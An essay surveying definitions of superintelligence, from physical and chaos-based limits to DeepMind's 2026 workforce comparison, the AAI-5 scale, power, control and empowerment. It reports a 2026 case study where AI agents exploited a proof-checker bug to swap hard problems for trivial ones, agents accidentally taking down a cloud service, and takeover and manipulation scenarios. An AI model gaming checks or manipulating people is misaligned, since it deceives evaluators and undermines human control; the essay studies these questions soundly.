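Some of these limits are too remote to constrain much. De Garis's hand-held artilect was supposed to run at 10⁴⁰ bits a second. If it weighed 100 grams, Bremermann's limit would let it run about a billion times faster. Landauer's principle is a much tighter constraint. If each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the artilect would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A computer that erased almost nothing could in principle avoid most of this energy use, but nobody has built one near that scale.

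The time that real-world processes take matters more in practice. A medical trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. A superintelligence might design a better trial, or find an early sign that predicts survival, but it would first need to know that the sign was reliable. Genewein and colleagues say that living organisms, economies and the weather may be too complicated to simulate precisely enough to replace experiments.

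Genewein and colleagues describe a formal version of "as intelligent as possible". AIXI is a theoretical agent that earns the highest average reward across all the tasks a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. Another agent may still beat it on a particular task. No computer can run AIXI, but real machines can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. So if Barta's phrase means AIXI, no machine could satisfy it. If it means the best that a physical machine can do, the limit depends on how much matter and energy the machine gets.

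Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits make it hard to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. For example, none of the entries in the table rules out a cure for ageing or guarantees one.

### Problems too hard to solve

Sceptics have used complexity more directly than any other limit against the idea of a godlike AI. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and each extra city multiplies the number. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but all known methods that guarantee the shortest route can take impractically long on a large list.

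The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that computational complexity limits AI less than people think. The theory is about finding exact answers in the worst case, but a delivery company faces ordinary cases and will accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. A planner can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots that navigate badly can work well there.

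The essay also discusses a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who thought complexity would stop an AI from rapidly improving itself into something godlike. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind increases with the square of its intelligence, meaning its skill at AI research. Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

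By that rule, however, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only design a mind of 1, so it could never have built the AI. If the team did build a mind of 2, that AI would have twice the team's ability and should do better than the team by a factor of 1.4, which gives a mind of about 2.8. The next would be about 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. Naam is therefore right that there's no runaway on this assumption, but the AI does improve on itself for a while. The calculation also assumes that the AI never gets more computers or time, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a powerful agent could get both.

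A firm limit on computation would apply to people too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in the essay, points out that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem efficiently to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than people got from evolution.

### The argument from chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant. If it could also analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no superintelligence in our universe could predict the future this way, even with unlimited memory and computing power, because it could never measure the present precisely enough.

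Their argument rests on chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures a temperature with a small error δ (delta), and the error grows at a rate λ (lambda), which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time T, the error will be about δ multiplied by e^(λT). The forecast stops being useful once that reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ (capital delta). Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

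T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If λ is 1 per day and Δ is one degree, an initial measurement error of 0.001 degrees gives a horizon of 6.9 days (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Reducing the error a thousandfold, to 0.000001 degrees, extends the horizon by about a week, to 13.8 days, and another thousandfold reduction would add only one more week. Forecasting a year ahead would require an error so small that, written as a decimal, it would have 158 zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit.

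No instrument could measure a temperature that precisely, and at that scale the idea of an exact temperature stops making sense. Heninger and Johnson note that thermal noise and quantum effects leave some uncertainty that no instrument can remove. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would let a player predict one more bounce.

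For the weather, the formula may overstate how far ahead a forecast can reach, because it allows any horizon if the first error is small enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) says that the equations for moving fluids seem to allow no forecast beyond a fixed horizon, however small the first error. One explanation is that small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster too. If each finer level of measurement adds half as much time to the forecast as the one before, gains of one day, then half a day, then a quarter will never total more than two days.

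Some things remain predictable despite chaos, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim otherwise. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, but January will probably be colder than July. A superintelligence might find many more patterns like this. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages shift unpredictably.

AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball article, thinks the human brain may be partly chaotic too, which would limit how precisely a machine could manipulate people. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. No intelligence could plan that chain in advance, because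 chaos would spoil the prediction at some step. The same page estimates that errors in predicting chaotic activity among neurons typically grow substantially in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of your brain would soon stop matching you.

But influencing people rarely requires predicting their every thought. An advertiser doesn't know which customers will buy the soap, but can be fairly sure that more of them will buy it at half price. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable. It suggests comparing the theory with the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other, but hadn't made that comparison itself. It suspects that a superintelligence wouldn't be very much better at brainwashing.

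### Control and advantage

Readers who commented on *You can't predict a game of pinball* on an online forum mostly accepted the physics. They objected to the inference that, because nobody can predict the ball, there is a limit to how well anyone can play. As Heninger himself notes, expert players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. This control means they don't have to predict 12 bounces in a row.

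In the same example, with λ at 1 per day, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in about a week if nobody intervenes. A controller that measures the system every day with that precision, and can correct it just as precisely, keeps the error from rising above about 0.003. It can do this for years without being able to forecast the system two weeks ahead.

Control doesn't always need much intelligence either. One commenter argued that speed, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for each other. For example, an upside-down pendulum normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, even though nothing measures which way it's leaning. According to Freeman Dyson's summary, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the mathematician John von Neumann had a similar hope, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable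 ones.

Von Neumann's hope was partly about the weather, which people still can't control very well. A controller has to be able to reach the system, push it hard enough and keep correcting it. AI Impacts adds that the corrections have to come faster than the errors grow. If parts of the brain are chaotic on a scale of less than a second, a machine would need constant access to someone's brain to control it precisely, and it wouldn't have that if it could only send the person a letter. Still, a machine could make people's choices more predictable without such precise control, for example by locking a door or offering a large salary.

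Another commenter argued that an AI only has to beat humans, not overcome the limits of physics. Chess programs beat the world champion even though nobody has found perfect play. A machine that can forecast prices 13.8 days ahead when its rivals can forecast only 6.9 is far from omniscient, but it could make a lot of money from the extra week.

The size of that advantage is harder to estimate. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb, so people using narrower AI systems might be able to compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests this may instead be because leaders also need charisma, and the most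 charismatic people aren't always the cleverest. It thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that the advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it's close to zero.

Greater intelligence can also fail to make up for a bad position. Someone in the pinball discussion pointed out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, if it could only play legal moves. That seems right, and it suggests that people could stay safe by keeping most of the advantages other than intelligence. Another commenter replied that people are giving AI systems as many of those advantages as they can.

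### What is left of "god-like"

Physics rules out the absolute readings of the word. A machine can't know everything, do everything that is logically possible, or be fully present everywhere at once. Even with cameras in every street on Earth, it would wait about a fifteenth of a second for a signal from the other side of the planet, and at least three minutes for one from Mars. Levandowski's all-seeing, ever-present machine is therefore impossible if he meant it literally. A schemer that plans a year of chance encounters in advance and never has to adjust the plan is also impossible.

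Nothing in the table rules out a machine with far more strength or skill than any person, so a machine could still resemble a limited god such as Thor or Hephaestus. It could also be inscrutable or worshipped, because those depend on what people understand and revere. Physics doesn't exclude a very good machine either, since Barta hasn't shown that goodness and capability trade off steeply.

These limits also don't rule out Wulfsohn's "complete power over humanity", although the phrase sounds like omnipotence. A zookeeper has nearly complete power over a tortoise because the keeper controls the fence and the food, and the tortoise can't do much about either. The keeper has this power without being able to forecast next month's weather or say exactly where the tortoise will walk tomorrow. Whether an AI could ever have such power over humanity depends on what people could do to stop it, and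 the laws of physics limit people too.

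## Definitions that compare the system with people

Physics limits what a machine could do, but the limits are too high to help anyone decide whether a particular system is superintelligent. Most writers instead define superintelligence by comparison with people. They choose a comparison class (the people the machine must outperform, with the tools and time those people get) and say by how much the machine must outperform it. Since 2010 the comparison class has grown from the single cleverest person to a workforce the size of a large company.

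### Chalmers's mouse and the Levels of AGI

The philosopher David Chalmers used three grades in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison roughly specifies how far beyond humans a superintelligence must be, which Good and Bostrom never did. But nobody has a scale that measures the intelligence of both mice and people. An algebra exam, for example, can't measure how far a mouse is behind a person, because the mouse scores zero however easy the questions are.

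Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used percentiles instead in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They graded performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and separately classed systems as narrow or general. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. A superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans", according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. Their term for a system that is both superhuman and general is artificial superintelligence.

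Showing that a system beats 100 percent of humans is very hard. If it beat every one of 1,000 people chosen at random, a statistician could be 95 percent confident only that it would beat at least 99.7 percent of humanity. The other 0.3 percent is about 25 million people, and the best in the world could easily be among them. Testing the system against champions works better for chess, but there are no world champions in diagnosing patients or settling family disputes. The top level also requires no margin of victory, so a system that beats the champion by one point qualifies.

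*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, and it gives Levels of AGI only partial credit for testability. Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need but didn't supply one, and they didn't fully specify how percentiles convert to levels. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" as too crude and proposed five levels of generality instead.

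*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) compares an AI with groups of people, using an economic model of firms. Each worker has some competence and some ability to coordinate with others, and a firm with only human workers can reach any average of their abilities. The set of all these averages is called a convex hull, and an AI is superintelligent if it "dominates" the hull. If that means scoring higher on every ability, the AI has to beat the best person at each one, because an average can't be higher than its highest member. The main novelty is that coordination is one of the abilities, so a brilliant system that couldn't work with others wouldn't qualify.

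### DeepMind's 2026 definition

An organisation can do much more than the average ability of its members suggests. A company of fairly ordinary engineers can design and build an airliner, which no engineer could do alone. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compare what an AI can do with what an organisation can achieve.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Each group works on a single problem for ten years, with the technology, textbooks and education available in 2010. The AI must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". It must do this on virtually all tasks that interest people, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold. The human side can be the best individual or a group of the best size, drawn from the entire population. The AI side can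 be millions of copies running at once.

Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, and 50,000 people put in 500,000. Genewein and colleagues say a group this big is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. If a career lasts 40 years, the minimum of 100,000 person-years is 2,500 careers spent on one problem. An AI ten times as fast would have one year to do better. If Bostrom's 400 chip engineers took five years, they used 2,000 person-years, a fiftieth of that minimum.

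Person-years aren't interchangeable, though. A million people could put in 100,000 person-years in about five weeks, but they would achieve much less than a smaller group working for longer, because some steps can't begin until others finish. The same problem affects the speed requirement, because no AI can finish a five-year drug trial in six months. Genewein and colleagues presumably either count such tasks among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows or want only the thinking to be faster, but they don't say which.

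Genewein and colleagues fix the date at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. Without a date, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer, so nothing could outperform them. They think the experts couldn't build one in ten years with 2010 technology. The actual decade supports their view, since by 2020 researchers had got as far as GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but was nowhere near superintelligent.

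Nobody can run this comparison. Today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010, and few funders would pay 10,000 of them to work on one problem until 2036 to provide a baseline. Genewein and colleagues admit that a benchmark built on their definition would be completely impractical, and that we might not recognise a superintelligence if we had one. The definition describes a test clearly enough, but people would have to guess the human result from historical records.

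Another possible definition, called "human obsolescence", needs no date. A system is superintelligent in this sense if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. Since the group could always ignore the system and do the work itself, a system that passes must be about as good as the group or better. This definition also works for tic-tac-toe, where a system that already plays perfectly passes because human advice can't improve its play.

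Genewein and colleagues set the obsolescence definition aside partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people might still be able to improve an AI's work long after it had overtaken them. They also thought it could be misunderstood, because people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile, even if they had no more thinking to contribute. This second reason is mostly a complaint about the name. The obsolescence definition looks better for anyone who wants a test they can run, since a laboratory could give a system the same problems twice, once alone and once with a human team.

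### The Legg-Hutter score

Behind DeepMind's definition is a formal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its co-authors, published in 2007. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. Each μ (mu) is an environment, which consists of a situation that responds to the agent's actions and a rule for rewarding the agent. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more.

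Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.4 in the simplest and the full reward in the others scores 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.575. The generalist counts as more intelligent, even though the specialist does better in the environment with the most weight.

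Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and K(μ) can't be computed in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will finish. AIXI would get the highest possible score, but Genewein and colleagues say the programs guaranteed to approximate it are impractical.

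The formula also doesn't include human performance, so it can't be used to identify a superintelligence until someone works out how people would score on it. Genewein and colleagues don't attempt this. They use the formula to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI some way along and superintelligence well beyond it, and that the exact thresholds therefore don't matter much.

The score is less neutral than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists often ignore this, since translating between languages adds only a fixed length, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite "universal intelligence" as a definition that presents a judgement about which abilities are desirable as a purely technical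 matter. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but someone would have to decide openly which tasks to include.

### The AAI-5 level

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks AI systems from AAI-0 (fixed scripts) to AAI-4 (full AGI), with superintelligence as AAI-5. The scale is modelled on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they use. Its definition of superintelligence is the most explicit of those in this section about how far a system must surpass people.

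The tester divides the tasks into families, such as web research or software repair, and gives the AI and teams of experts the same tasks under the same limits. Each result gets a quality score from 0 to 1. For each family, the standardised margin is

m = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error measures how much the average gap might vary by chance. Chojecki suggests a threshold of about 2, which corresponds roughly to the usual 95 percent standard for statistical significance. The coverage fraction is the share of families in which the AI reaches the threshold, and it must be at least 0.95. But the same rule also requires the AI to reach the threshold in every family, so a passing AI's coverage is always 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and says he keeps the 0.95 as a reminder.

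A standardised margin measures how sure the tester can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose passing requires a margin of at least 2, the AI scores 0.01 higher than the experts on average, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks the standard error is smaller and the margin is exactly 2, so the AI passes. With 10,000 tasks the margin is 10, although the AI's average lead is still 0.01. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both require a machine that *far* surpasses people, and a lead of one percentage point hardly meets that requirement.

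An AAI-5 system must pass five more gates. These cover whether its self-improvement is sustained or accelerating, how well it coordinates and predicts, what it costs to run, how often it improves itself or adopts new tools, and how far its overall score exceeds the AAI-4 level. A system that beat every team of experts but had stopped changing would therefore fail.

Anyone running this test must first choose the tasks, families, scoring rules, expert teams and cost limits, decide which results count as 0 and 1 on each scale, and publish the thresholds. Chojecki allows the best automated systems to stand in for the experts, in which case the test no longer compares the AI with people. His synthetic experiments illustrate how the arithmetic works, but not how a real system compares with real experts. It isn't clear that anyone else has used the test.

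Chojecki also offers a proof that an AAI-3 system ("baby AGI") will reach AAI-5 in finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that every margin below the threshold keeps growing by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. Anything that grows this way must eventually pass the threshold, so the proof assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute.

### How the systems of late 2026 compare

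The strongest systems of late 2026 do extremely well on some hard tests. According to Genewein and colleagues, models are quickly approaching human level on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and many existing benchmarks are nearly saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

Results on open problems are more impressive, if they hold up. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced a proof about when a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down, and candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. They also cite a proposed proof, from November 2026, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

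These results allow a rough comparison with DeepMind's imaginary workforce. Both conjectures were public in 2010, and researchers settled neither in the next ten years. If the new proofs are correct, AI has helped do what experts did not do in that decade. But only a small number of specialists worked on each problem, and nobody knows what 10,000 well-coordinated mathematicians would have achieved.

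A software example gives a better sense of how large the gap might be. In July 2026 an AI-driven project translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An engineer translating 200 lines a day would need 2,500 working days, or about eleven person-years, to do the same. That speed is remarkable, but the work is still far less than the 100,000 person-years at which DeepMind's definition starts.

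No current system comes close to the required breadth. Genewein and colleagues think today's models are clearly limited in learning continually, working through very long tasks and planning reliably, all of which a ten-year project needs. They also argue that AI's achievements so far mostly combine familiar ideas or explore a framework that people supplied. In 2025, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a harder test: whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said the answer was clearly no.

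The best systems are superhuman in the narrow sense of Levels of AGI, but they aren't superintelligent by DeepMind's definition. They would also fail the obsolescence test wherever a researcher's direction still improves their work. Nobody can say whether they reach AAI-5 without running the test, but it is very unlikely because they would have to win in every family.

Even an excellent score would need checking, because a system can earn one by exploiting a flaw in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a September 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An examiner who looked only at the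 scores would have thought the agents were producing excellent mathematics. A stronger system is more likely to find such a bug, and its work is harder for a person to check by hand.

### Learning and competence

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks definitions like Good's and Bostrom's measure the wrong thing. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he points out that people call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, though she can't yet do much, and call an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. In people, learning ability and competence usually go together, so it rarely matters which one we mean. But if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and nobody would say she had lost her intelligence.

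AI developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a model, freezing it and releasing copies that perform tasks without learning from them. Drexler thinks this separation matters for safety because a fixed system is easier to predict than one that keeps changing, and because people who assume that a superintelligence must constantly learn may overlook safer designs.

Suppose one system knows everything that people knew in 2026 but can no longer learn, and another knows very little but can master any profession in a week. The first would easily score higher on an exam in 2026. If somebody founds a new science in 2027, the second will soon be better at it. Under Good's definition, the first system is the stronger candidate for superintelligence, but that would have to change when the new science arrives, since that is also an intellectual activity.

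*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favors the second system. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently an AI acquires new skills, and it rejects human performance as the reference point. The Legg-Hutter score also rewards learning, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should therefore be compared with a model's design and training method, not with the finished model.

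Someone defending definitions based on competence can reply that learning is itself a task, so it belongs on the list. Morris and colleagues included it when they required general systems to learn new skills. DeepMind's definition covers it less directly. A group working on one problem for ten years learns a great deal along the way, so an AI must either learn too or already know enough to outperform the group without learning. This reply seems good enough to save the definitions, but Drexler's distinction still matters, because an engineer told only that a system is "superintelligent" wouldn't know whether it will behave the same way next month.

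### Uneven abilities

AI systems' abilities are much less even than people's, and researchers call them "jagged". A person who is very good at mathematics is usually at least passable at planning a trip. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems, and two Gemini 3 models did best overall. Across the systems, factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Among the weakest were planning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which babies develop early.

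GPT-4 and GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced, were uneven too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives them 27 and 57 percent, respectively, on a scale that compares an AI with a well-educated adult. It also reports a serious weakness in long-term memory, and the overall scores don't show this unevenness.

Any definition that says "virtually all" has a weakness, because the share of tasks at which a system is superhuman doesn't show how much the remaining tasks matter. Suppose a test has 40 families of tasks, and two systems are each superhuman in 38 of them, or 95 percent. If the first system fails at writing limericks and judging cheese, few people would care. But if the second can't remember last week's work or plan ahead, it can't run a long project by itself.

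One reply is to combine the scores so that a very low score counts for more than it would in an ordinary average. Chojecki uses a geometric mean for his overall index. If a system scores 1 on nine equally weighted abilities and 0.1 on the tenth, its ordinary average is 0.91 but its geometric mean is 0.79, and a zero on any ability makes the whole index zero. This method penalises a system for being unable to plan, but also for being unable to judge cheese. The tester can give less important abilities less weight, but then has to defend the weights.

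A definition of superintelligence only needs to identify when a system has reached that level, not describe every system on the way, but this means the label will come late. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI, which need only match the median person on most tasks, to be superhuman at many of them. By the time a system with uneven abilities is superhuman at its weakest tasks, it may have been extremely good at its strongest ones for years. Waiting until a system qualifies as superintelligent before taking precautions could therefore mean waiting too long.

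### A human baseline that keeps rising

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that "human" isn't a well-defined standard. People differ in education, culture and the tools they have, and there's no agreement on which tasks to use, or what resources to allow, when comparing them with a machine. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do in an hour what once took a week. So an AI could be superhuman when it was released and merely human ten years later, without changing, because people had got better tools.

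Comparing the system with experts who have only 2010 technology keeps later inventions from changing the standard. The choice of 2010 is somewhat arbitrary, as was the length of the metre, but a standard only has to stay fixed. People applying the definition still have to guess how a hypothetical group would perform, but they are all guessing about the same group.

A fixed baseline, such as the experts of 2010, will seem less impressive as it ages. It also leaves out the people who matter most to writers on AI risk, those who would be alive to resist a dangerous system. They will have whatever tools exist at the time, including other AIs. A machine that could outperform an entire research field from 2010 might still lose to a security team in 2030 that used nearly equal machines.

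## Definitions by control over the environment

A comparison with people measures how well a machine thinks, which may not be the most important thing to know about a dangerous machine. A system that could outperform a whole research field is harmless if it can't affect anything. Some researchers therefore look at control over the environment, the degree to which a system's choices determine what happens around it. Hogarth used a similar idea when he required God-like AI to be able to transform the world around it. He didn't say by how much, but others have tried to quantify this control.

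### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that risk depends on power rather than intelligence. They think intelligence is too poorly defined to compare species by, let alone to put on a single scale. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

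Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they would rather limit its power than rely on giving it the right aims. The usual fear is that capable systems will gain power and people will then lose control of them. Many writers on superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods that engineers already use to limit power, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, actions that people can reverse, and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires.

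They also expect people to keep up with AI by using it, and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help. They allow for a few exceptions, such as chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They conclude that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, though their analysis excludes military AI.

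They are right that power matters, but this doesn't show that people will keep it. A chess player who copies a program's moves is as strong as the program only while it recommends good ones. Likewise, people working with an AI are at least as capable as the AI alone if it does what they want, but whether it will is the point in dispute. An AI could also be more intelligent than its users in the sense used by the "human obsolescence" test, which is that their help no longer improves the result.

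Companies also have reasons to give capable systems more power. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the market to restrain them, because a poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. This argument seems plausible for a system that fails every week, but it is less reassuring for one that works well for five years, takes over most of a company's operations and then fails. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is just another tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles earlier technologies, since effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

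A separate problem with their definition of power is that it doesn't distinguish between changing the world and changing it in a chosen way, as a definition of control must. People changed the climate mostly by accident, while burning coal and oil for other reasons, and they have found it very hard to stop. They have modified the environment enormously without having much control over it.

### Setting and getting goals

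In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build that distinction into their definition of control. They object that people who write about losing control to AI rarely define the term. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. An honest lottery winner didn't control the draw, because buying a ticket isn't a reliable way to win. Influence over the surroundings isn't enough either, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook.

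They list four things that control requires. In a town trying to prevent floods, for example, the council must first be able to agree on a goal and change it later. Second, the town needs a working control loop, with gauges that measure the river, someone who decides when to close the floodgates, and gates that actually close. Third, it needs enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does, which engineers call requisite variety. Pumps that can drain only one street will fail if ten flood at once. Fourth, the town's departments need compatible goals, because the plan won't work if the finance office saves money by switching off the pumps.

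An AI can interfere with any of these without being clever. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals with fake submissions. In both cases people lose some control, although no AI gains any. AI agents working on the code of Amazon's cloud service inadvertently shut it down, which disrupted communications around the world. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time.

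That conclusion depends heavily on how broad the definition is. A burst water main also reduces a town's control over its streets. But Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and they think anyone who says it has been lost should specify who lost it and at what level. For example, a journal's editors can lose control of their inbox while scientists keep control of their research. We therefore can't determine from the damage a system does whether it is superintelligent.

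The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems might seize vast power isn't enough to show that people would lose theirs. One party can sometimes gain power without others losing any. For example, a new machine that could move mountains wouldn't stop anyone from cooking dinner. A full description of a powerful AI would therefore have to cover both what it can determine and what people can still determine.

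Chin and colleagues' definition doesn't give a way to compare amounts of control. What counts as plausible and reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A hermit who wants only to sit under a tree may achieve every goal he sets, while a president who wants to end a war may fail. The hermit is more fully "in control" of his own goals, but the president can determine far more of what happens. Comparing their control requires counting the outcomes each could bring about.

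### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a count in 2005 and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one, even if they have no wine to open, because it gives them another option. Empowerment measures an agent's options in bits. One bit is a choice between two distinguishable results, and each further bit doubles the number of results.

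The formal definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting, and receives it by observing what happens. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations:

𝔈 = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent observes afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is how much the action reveals about the observation. "Max" means the largest difference the agent could achieve by changing the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

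Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. If the buttons always work, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If each button does the opposite a tenth of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the lamp turns on or off at random regardless of which button is pressed, empowerment is zero, however often the lamp lights up. Empowerment therefore excludes the lottery winner, as Chin and colleagues' definition does.

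When every action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on a large open grid might be able to step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It has 25 possible sequences of two moves, but many end in the same place, so it can reach only 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, and eight that are two steps away. Its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, the same agent can reach only five cells in two moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

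Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every position in a ten-by-ten maze. With five moves, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells).

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense, because only changes it can observe count. In another experiment, a grid contained a box. When the agent could both push and perceive the box, it had more empowerment near the box, because it could choose where the box ended up. When it could still push the box but not perceive it, the box made no difference to its empowerment.

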